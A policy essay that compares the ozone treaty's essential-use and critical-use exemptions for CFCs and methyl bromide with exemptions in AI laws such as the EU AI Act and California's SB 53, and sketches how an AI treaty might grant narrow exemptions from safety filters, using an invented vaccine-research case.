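For methyl bromide, the Parties replaced the test of society's needs with a test of market disruption. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, adopted in 1997, a use can be critical if going without the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption". The government requesting the exemption judges whether it would, and the technology panel does not review that judgment. *Decision IX/6* doesn't define the market or set a minimum size for the disruption.

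The panel does review the other conditions. As with CFCs, there must be no feasible alternative, users must keep their use and emissions low, and stocks must be insufficient. The country must also be working to develop alternatives and get them approved. But an alternative counts only if it is available to the particular user and suits "the crops and circumstances of the nomination". A fumigant that works well in one soil may be useless in another, and a government can cite that difference when it requests an exemption.

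In 2004 the Parties also gave the nominating government some control over how its economic claims were judged. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/4*, a government that says the alternatives are too expensive must explain how it reached that conclusion, and the panel judges the claim by the same method. The Parties hoped that governments would eventually adopt a common approach. Until they did, two countries with identical farms could get different results.

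| | Essential use | Critical use |
|---|---|---|
| Who shows that the use matters? | The government makes the case and the panel reviews it | The government decides for itself |
| Who checks the alternatives? | The panel | The panel, using the government's method for costs |
| Whose loss counts? | Society's | Mainly that of the users and their market |
| How long does it last? | A stated period, with yearly reviews of quantity and two-yearly reviews of need; indefinitely for laboratories | A stated period, with yearly reviews |
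| What happens in an emergency? | The Secretariat can approve up to 20 tonnes | The country can use up to 20 tonnes after notifying the Secretariat |

The emergency rules for CFCs and methyl bromide differ in the same way as the main tests. A government has to ask before it uses extra CFCs, but for methyl bromide it only has to notify the Secretariat. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, the Secretariat and the panel then assess whether the use was critical, but the gas may already have been applied to the soil by then.

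### The 2003 dispute

Industrialised countries had to stop using methyl bromide by 2005, except for critical uses and some treatments of traded goods. By the time the Parties met in Nairobi in November 2003, 12 of them had submitted 95 nominations for critical uses, totalling 14,903 tonnes. The United States requested nearly 10,000 tonnes of this. The nominations included 352 tonnes for golf course turf, a use that is hard to describe as critical for the functioning of society.

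The methyl bromide committee was divided, and its advice did not make the decision any easier. It had put some nominations in a new category called "noted", meaning that it neither recommended nor rejected them. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the committee did this grudgingly instead of saying that it could not recommend them.

The EU proposed limiting each country's exemptions to 30 per cent of its total consumption. Japan thought this too high, while the United States argued that the treaty gave no legal basis for a limit. The United States, Canada and New Zealand wanted exemptions for several years at a time. Norway, Switzerland and the committee wanted one-year exemptions. The committee feared that longer ones would discourage farmers from adopting alternatives.

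Other countries worried about competition. Mexico, supported by Argentina and Guatemala, said exemptions for rich countries would hurt developing countries in export markets. A representative of the fumigation industry asked the Parties not to punish users who had already tried to give up the gas. A grower who had paid for an alternative could lose sales to a neighbour who had lobbied for an exemption.

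The American delegation told the meeting that its farmers had no substitutes. In its closing statement, it warned that a refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that allowed the country to make progress in international bodies. Gareau interprets this as a threat to leave the treaty. The passage he quotes doesn't go that far, but India Environment Portal's *The US and the EU clash again* (2003) also reported a warning that the United States might override the treaty if it didn't get its way. The delegation may have been threatening the other Parties, describing its difficulties with Congress, or both.

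Delegates negotiated almost without a break from Monday to Friday but failed to agree. They told the panel to replace "noted" with a clear answer, either "recommended", "not recommended" or "unable to assess". They also arranged an extra meeting in Montreal for March 2004.

European Sources Online reports that some EU members had also asked for large exemptions, so the dispute was not simply between America and Europe. It gives these demands and the American ones as the main reason the Nairobi meeting had failed.

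In Montreal the Parties agreed to separate limits on how much methyl bromide users could apply and how much companies could produce for them, according to the IISD. This let users meet part of their need from old stock. The Parties also described critical uses as "limited, temporary derogations" and required countries that wanted further exemptions to submit a plan for ending them.

### Competing estimates of the farmers' losses

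Both sides had economists to support them. Gareau describes research by Stephen DeCanio and Catherine Norman, who found that ending the use of methyl bromide on strawberries and tomatoes would benefit society as a whole. In a separate paper, Norman calculated that growers would bear only a fraction of the cost estimated in the American nomination. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, funded by the California Strawberry Commission, found that some American growers would lose income and lose some sales to competing regions.

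The two groups made different assumptions about prices, how much shoppers would cut back when strawberries became more expensive, and how consumption would change over time. They also used different data on costs and harvests, some from the nominations and some from experimental plots.

The income a grower loses without methyl bromide depends on what happens to the crop's price. Suppose a grower sells 1,000 crates of strawberries at $10 each with methyl bromide, and loses a tenth of the crop without it. If every grower has the same problem and the price rises to $11, the remaining 900 crates bring in $9,900, only 1 per cent less than before, because shoppers bear most of the cost. If growers elsewhere fill the gap and the price stays at $10, the 900 crates bring in $9,000, which is 10 per cent less.

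A small loss to society can therefore include a serious loss to a few farms, and both studies could be roughly right. The critical-use test didn't define which kind of loss counted, so the American government could choose the one that supported its request.

Gareau thinks methyl bromide had little to do with the growers' real difficulties. He points to the cost of land and labour and to competition from China, which had overtaken the United States in sales of frozen strawberries to Japan. His explanation is plausible, but a grower who is already losing sales has more reason to fear a smaller harvest.

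Gareau also reports that in 2003 the methyl bromide committee found feasible alternatives for every use in strawberries and tomatoes. The American government replied with studies from particular places, which Gareau sees as dismissing the committee's broader knowledge. But the test depended on the circumstances of each nomination, and in 2004 the Parties recognised that alternatives feasible for most uses were not always feasible in the cases before them. The fault seems to lie more in how the Parties had written the test than in how the United States used it.

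### Did the exemptions do more harm than good?

Gareau mainly criticizes the Parties for shifting from judging what society needed to protecting the profits of particular growers. He notes that the EPA called the essential-use threshold "high" and significantly different from the one for methyl bromide. He also says the Parties first agreed to exempt critical agricultural uses in 1995 in response to opposition from American farming interests, and that European negotiators accepted the exemption very reluctantly.

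The delay mattered for the ozone layer. In the mid-1990s, experts estimated that phasing out methyl bromide by 2001 would do more to reduce the excess of ozone-destroying chemicals than any other remaining step. They later lowered their estimate of how much harm each tonne of methyl bromide did, but still gave it the highest priority.

A defender of the exemptions could reply that they kept the United States in the treaty. If the Parties had refused them, American growers might have gone on using the gas without limits from the Parties or a yearly review by the panel. The United States did stay, but nobody can know whether it would have left without the exemptions, and its delegates had strong reason to make that risk sound serious.

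It is easier to show that the exemptions shrank. The figures below measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of the decline.

| Year of use | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Almost 10,000 tonnes | Exemptions for the United States |
| 2007 | More than 5,000 tonnes | Exemptions for the United States |
| 2007 | 700 tonnes | Exemptions for the EU |
| 2009 | 19.5% of the 1991 level | Request by the United States |

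The 2005 and 2007 figures are Gareau's. The last figure comes from the EPA's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, which attributes the smaller request partly to new alternatives on the market. The EPA's *List of Critical Uses* shows that golf courses, tobacco, ginger and pistachios eventually dropped off the American list. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/9* records that in 2018, when the Parties considered exemptions for 2019 and 2020, they noted "significant reductions" in many countries' requests.

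The panel received its last nomination in 2025 and none in 2026. It estimates that the world has phased out about 62,000 tonnes of methyl bromide over 30 years, counting what users gave up both before the exemptions and afterwards.

Gareau wrote in 2010 that further successes like the end of CFCs would be "unlikely at the worst, sluggish at best" unless the science was certain and the United States could see an economic gain. "Sluggish" was about right for methyl bromide, as critical-use requests continued for twenty years after the 2005 deadline. But CFC inhalers also kept their exemption for almost twenty years, under a stricter test. The easier test for methyl bromide therefore probably broadened the range of exempted uses, to include golf courses for example, more than it prolonged the exemptions, though this compares only two chemicals with very different users.

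Yearly reviews may have mattered more than the wording of either test. Users still release large amounts of methyl bromide through treatments that never needed a critical-use exemption. The treaty doesn't limit methyl bromide for quarantine, which stops pests from spreading between countries, or for *pre-shipment* treatment, which exporters carry out shortly before goods leave. These two uses accounted for about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, nearly as much as the American exemption for 2005.

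Quarantine officers may need methyl bromide for some pests for a long time. For pre-shipment treatment, however, the panel reports that several alternatives work at least as well and are safer. It suggests that governments consider limiting the pre-shipment exemption and warns that many governments still confuse pre-shipment treatment with quarantine. Meanwhile, the amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has stopped falling.

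## Writing exemptions into AI rules

Most exemptions in today's AI laws cover a whole category, as the ozone treaty's quarantine exemption does. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 exempt certain kinds of model, developer or use in advance, so nobody has to apply and no expert checks whether the exemption is still necessary.

### What AI laws already exempt

The EU column below follows the AI Act as amended in July 2026, using the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The other column follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

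| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Military and national security | Leaves out AI systems used exclusively for these purposes, whoever runs them | Gives way to conflicting federal contracts, and does not count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk |
| Scientific research | Leaves out systems and models built and used solely for research | No general exemption, but sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment |
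| Openly released models | Fewer documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk | No exemption |
| Smaller developers | Simpler procedures and help with compliance | Fewer duties for companies without large revenues |
| Models already on the market | General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply | Transparency reports only for new or substantially modified models |

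Some of these exemptions are wider than they look. SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, so smaller companies have duties but face no such penalty for ignoring them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended relief for small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones. But in the EU, a small company whose model carries systemic risk still has the same basic duties as a large one.

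The EU's AI Act is also generous to older products. It classes some systems as high-risk, including some for police and border control. If a company put such a system on the market before the rules apply, it generally has to comply only if it later changes the design significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that one unit lawfully on the market before the cut-off date is enough to cover other units of the same type and model. Under a similar ozone rule, a factory that had sold one CFC refrigerator could have kept making that model for years. The exemption gives companies a reason to rush systems out just before the cut-off.

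In the same amendment, the EU gave companies 16 more months to comply with the rules on many high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing the systems were late, which had made compliance harder than expected. This was a reasonable judgment about feasibility, since companies can't follow unfinished standards. But the extension also covered companies that could have complied on time. A panel that looked at each use separately might have found that some needed no extension.

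The AI Act contains a few permissions that resemble an ozone exemption. A national regulator can let a company sell a particular high-risk system before completing the compulsory assessment, for exceptional reasons such as protecting lives or key infrastructure. The permission lasts only while the assessment continues, and other EU governments and the Commission have 15 days to object. However, the regulator must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, so a company can't use the permission to sell a system that lacks a required safeguard. If the regulator approves their plan, companies can also test a high-risk system in real conditions for six months, and for another six if they explain why.

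Neither permission applies to the duties on general-purpose models, and SB 53 has no equivalent. Legislators may have seen little need for one, because most of these duties involve assessing, documenting and reporting risks, which a company can do whatever the state of the technology. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the laws in New York and Illinois have a similar focus. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

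That could change. In November 2026, California published its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Once a law requires a working safeguard by a fixed date, some developers will be unable to comply, and others will falsely claim that they can't. An exemption for a whole category can't distinguish between the two groups.

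### How the essential-use test worked for other chemicals

The EU has tried to apply the ozone treaty's essential-use test more widely. The European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024) covers the most harmful chemicals, such as those that cause cancer or disrupt hormones.

The Commission kept the 1992 test's two main conditions, a public need and the lack of an acceptable alternative, but found the original criteria "not general enough" to work in all EU chemicals law. It therefore listed needs that could qualify, including treating illness, supplying energy, defence, research and protecting cultural heritage. A chemical that only adds convenience, decoration or luxury would normally fail the test. Under the Commission's approach, each law specifies whether an alternative must be technically and economically feasible.

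It also made clear that officials should judge each use of a chemical in its setting. A chemical may be essential in a surgical lamp but not in a shop lamp. Officials should look for alternatives across the whole market and accept a product that performs somewhat worse if society can tolerate the lower performance.

Other EU laws already use parts of this idea. Governments can get permission to use an unapproved pesticide or preservative to protect cultural heritage if they have no appropriate alternative. By 2024 they had requested this only to protect museum objects with nitrogen produced on site. Companies can sell a new kind of mercury product only if it provides significant health or environmental benefits that no practical mercury-free alternative can.

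This is encouraging but limited evidence that the test can be adapted to a new field. The Commission's criteria have no legal effect until legislators write them into a particular law. When the Commission published them, 32 years after the Parties adopted theirs, no EU law defined an essential use. If the original wording needed this much work to cover other chemicals, it will need more to cover AI.

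### Adapting the test to AI

| Condition in the ozone treaty | Condition for an AI exemption |
|---|---|
| The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for society | The model serves a named public need, in a named use |
| No feasible and acceptable alternative exists | No model that follows the rule does the job well enough, and no other way of following the rule would let this model do it |
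| Existing stocks can't meet the need | Nobody can supply a suitable model that is older than the rule or already has an exemption |
| Users keep their use and emissions low | As few people as possible have access, to as few copies as possible, for as short a time as possible |

An exemption should name a narrow need, such as "designing influenza vaccines for next winter", so that a panel can check whether each user belongs on the list. "Medical research" would be too broad because it would cover almost any question about biology. The panel could look for alternatives by giving other models a sample of the applicant's real work.

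A model that follows the rule counts as an alternative, while an older model without the safeguard is more like recycled halon, because using it avoids releasing another dangerous model. Unlike halon, a model never runs out, so one good older model could meet the needs of every later applicant. But models become outdated quickly, so the panel should test whether the older one is still good enough.

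The decision reproduced by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat also required the ozone experts to recommend steps to make alternatives available as soon as possible. AI rules could likewise require applicants for an exemption to say who is building a version that follows the rule and when it will be ready. The panel could use that date to set the exemption's end date.

### Where the test fits AI badly

The Parties could correct a mistaken CFC exemption. A country allowed 75 tonnes could make or import only that much, and the Parties could allow it nothing the next year. But if a government lets a developer publish a model's weights for one year, people will still have copies after the year ends, so the exemption is in effect permanent.

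A model that stays on the developer's own servers is easier to control, because the developer can turn the filter back on. Even then, users keep the answers they have received. For a similar problem, the AI Act lets police use a high-risk system in an emergency and ask for permission afterwards, but if the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results. That works for a list of suspects, but it wouldn't erase a scientist's memory of how to make a virus more dangerous.

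The possible harm is also harder to limit. Scientists could estimate how much ozone a tonne of CFCs would destroy, and no single tonne mattered much, but a single copy of a dangerous enough AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. An AI exemption should therefore also require that governments can end it and that they find the harm that could happen before then tolerable. The feasibility panel can judge whether an exemption can be ended, but specialists in weapons and security should judge the harm.

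### A vaccine model without a filter

In this invented case, a treaty requires every developer to screen biological questions with an approved filter from 1 January 2028. A state nominates a vaccine-research model, built by its national health institute, for an exemption. The state wants 45 laboratories to download the model without the filter and keep it for three years, because the filter blocks questions that vaccine designers need to ask. If the AI Act's research exemption applied, a model built and used solely for science might not need permission.

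The panel asks the state for:

- a statement from its health ministry naming the vaccines and explaining the need for them
- 2,000 real questions from the institute's researchers, with the filter's response to each
- answers to the refused questions from other models, both new and old
- a list of the laboratories and what each one studies
- a plan, with a date, for a filter that can handle the refused questions

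The ministry wants influenza vaccines that will still work after the virus mutates, which meets the first condition. The filter blocks 240 of the 2,000 questions, or 12 per cent. Other models with approved filters answer 150 of the 240 well enough, and an unfiltered model from before the rule answers another 30. The remaining 60 all concern how influenza viruses escape antibodies. Every approved filter blocks this subject, so the institute can't solve the problem by switching filters. Only nine of the 45 laboratories study antibody escape. The filter's maker expects a better version by September 2028, and testers will need three months to check it.

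> We recommend an exemption only for questions about how influenza viruses escape antibodies. It should cover 36 named scientists at nine laboratories and end on 31 December 2028, or 30 days after a better filter passes its tests if that comes first. No laboratory should download the model, because nobody could end the exemption afterwards. The institute should run a single copy on its own servers, keep the filter on for all other questions and users, and record every exempted exchange for an outside reviewer to read each month. Three of our 20 members would refuse the request, because someone trying to make a more dangerous virus would ask many of the same questions. We have not assessed that danger, and the Parties should consult biosecurity experts before they decide.

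The state would get much less than it wanted, and the Parties could still refuse. The dissenting members' objection is strong because the questions that every approved filter blocks are probably among the most dangerous in the sample. A panel that considered only need and alternatives would tend to recommend exemptions for these questions.

An AI treaty would also need a faster exemption process for health emergencies, because a new influenza strain could spread around the world in the time that an ordinary exemption nomination took under the ozone treaty. The process might require a decision within two weeks and limit each exemption to 90 days.

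### The same request under a market test

Now suppose the treaty copied the critical-use test for methyl bromide. The state would decide for itself whether refusing the exemption would cause a "significant market disruption". It could argue that the institute's commercial partner would lose sales to a foreign vaccine maker, and the panel could not dispute this. A cosmetics company with a similar model could make the same argument, though few people would call its work a public need.

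The panel would still look for alternatives, but only ones that suited the applicant's circumstances. The institute might reject the other developers' models because its data can't leave the country, and the older model because it doesn't work with the laboratories' software. The panel would then find no alternative for any of the 240 refused questions.

| | Essential-use test | Market-disruption test |
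|---|---|---|
| Who judges the need? | The panel reviews the state's case | The state |
| Refused questions without an alternative | 60 | 240 |
| Laboratories covered | 9 | Up to 45 |
| Can laboratories download the model? | No | Probably not, since users must still keep the risk low |
| End date | 31 December 2028 | Probably the same, but renewal would be easier |

The foreign vaccine maker could then complain that the exemption had disrupted its market, and its government could nominate the company's model for an exemption too. Growers in competing countries had the same worry about methyl bromide exemptions.

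The essential-use test ignores companies whose products are useful but not essential, even if they face ruin because nobody can yet build the safeguard they need. A market test does help these companies, but a short extension for all of them, or public money to develop the safeguard, would help them without rewarding whichever company has the best lobbyists.

### When a state won't disclose

An army laboratory might build the same vaccine model to protect soldiers from biological weapons, and its government might refuse to reveal anything about it. Armed forces could keep using old halon without an exemption because the ozone treaty didn't restrict its use. An AI treaty can't avoid the problem this way, because a rule requiring a model to have a filter does restrict use. The European Commission's criteria count defence as a critical function of society, so a military model could pass an essential-use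 test, but only if the panel could examine it.

Governments could leave military models out of the treaty, as the AI Act leaves them out of its rules. Military powers would be more willing to join, and negotiators would not spend years on rules that nobody could enforce. The word "exclusively" narrows the Act's exemption, so a company can't exempt a public chatbot by also selling it to an army. But an excluded model is no less dangerous if somebody steals it, and other governments would not know it existed.

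A few experts with security clearance could instead examine the model in confidence and report only whether it met the conditions. Other governments would learn more from this than from a state's own word. The EU already keeps a restricted register of high-risk systems for police and border control, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. However, EU members trust one another far more than the United States and China do. Neither country is likely to show a military model to the other's experts, and a reviewer from a friendly country would not reassure the rival. Confidential review could probably work within an alliance.

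The least demanding option is a declaration, which could be modelled on SB 53. Under that law, a developer that withholds information from a published document for national security must describe what it left out and why, as far as security allows, and keep the original for five years. A state could declare each year how many of its military models lack a required safeguard, which safeguard it is, which ministry is responsible and when that ministry will review the decision. Other governments could not check the declaration, but an official in the state's own government would have to count the models and sign the declaration, and a later inquiry could compare it with the records.

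Rival powers will probably accept no more than a declaration at first. A declaration should be enough only for models that nobody outside the government and its contractors can use. If the army wanted to share its vaccine model with civilian hospitals, the state would have to nominate the model for an exemption in the ordinary way or leave the filter on.
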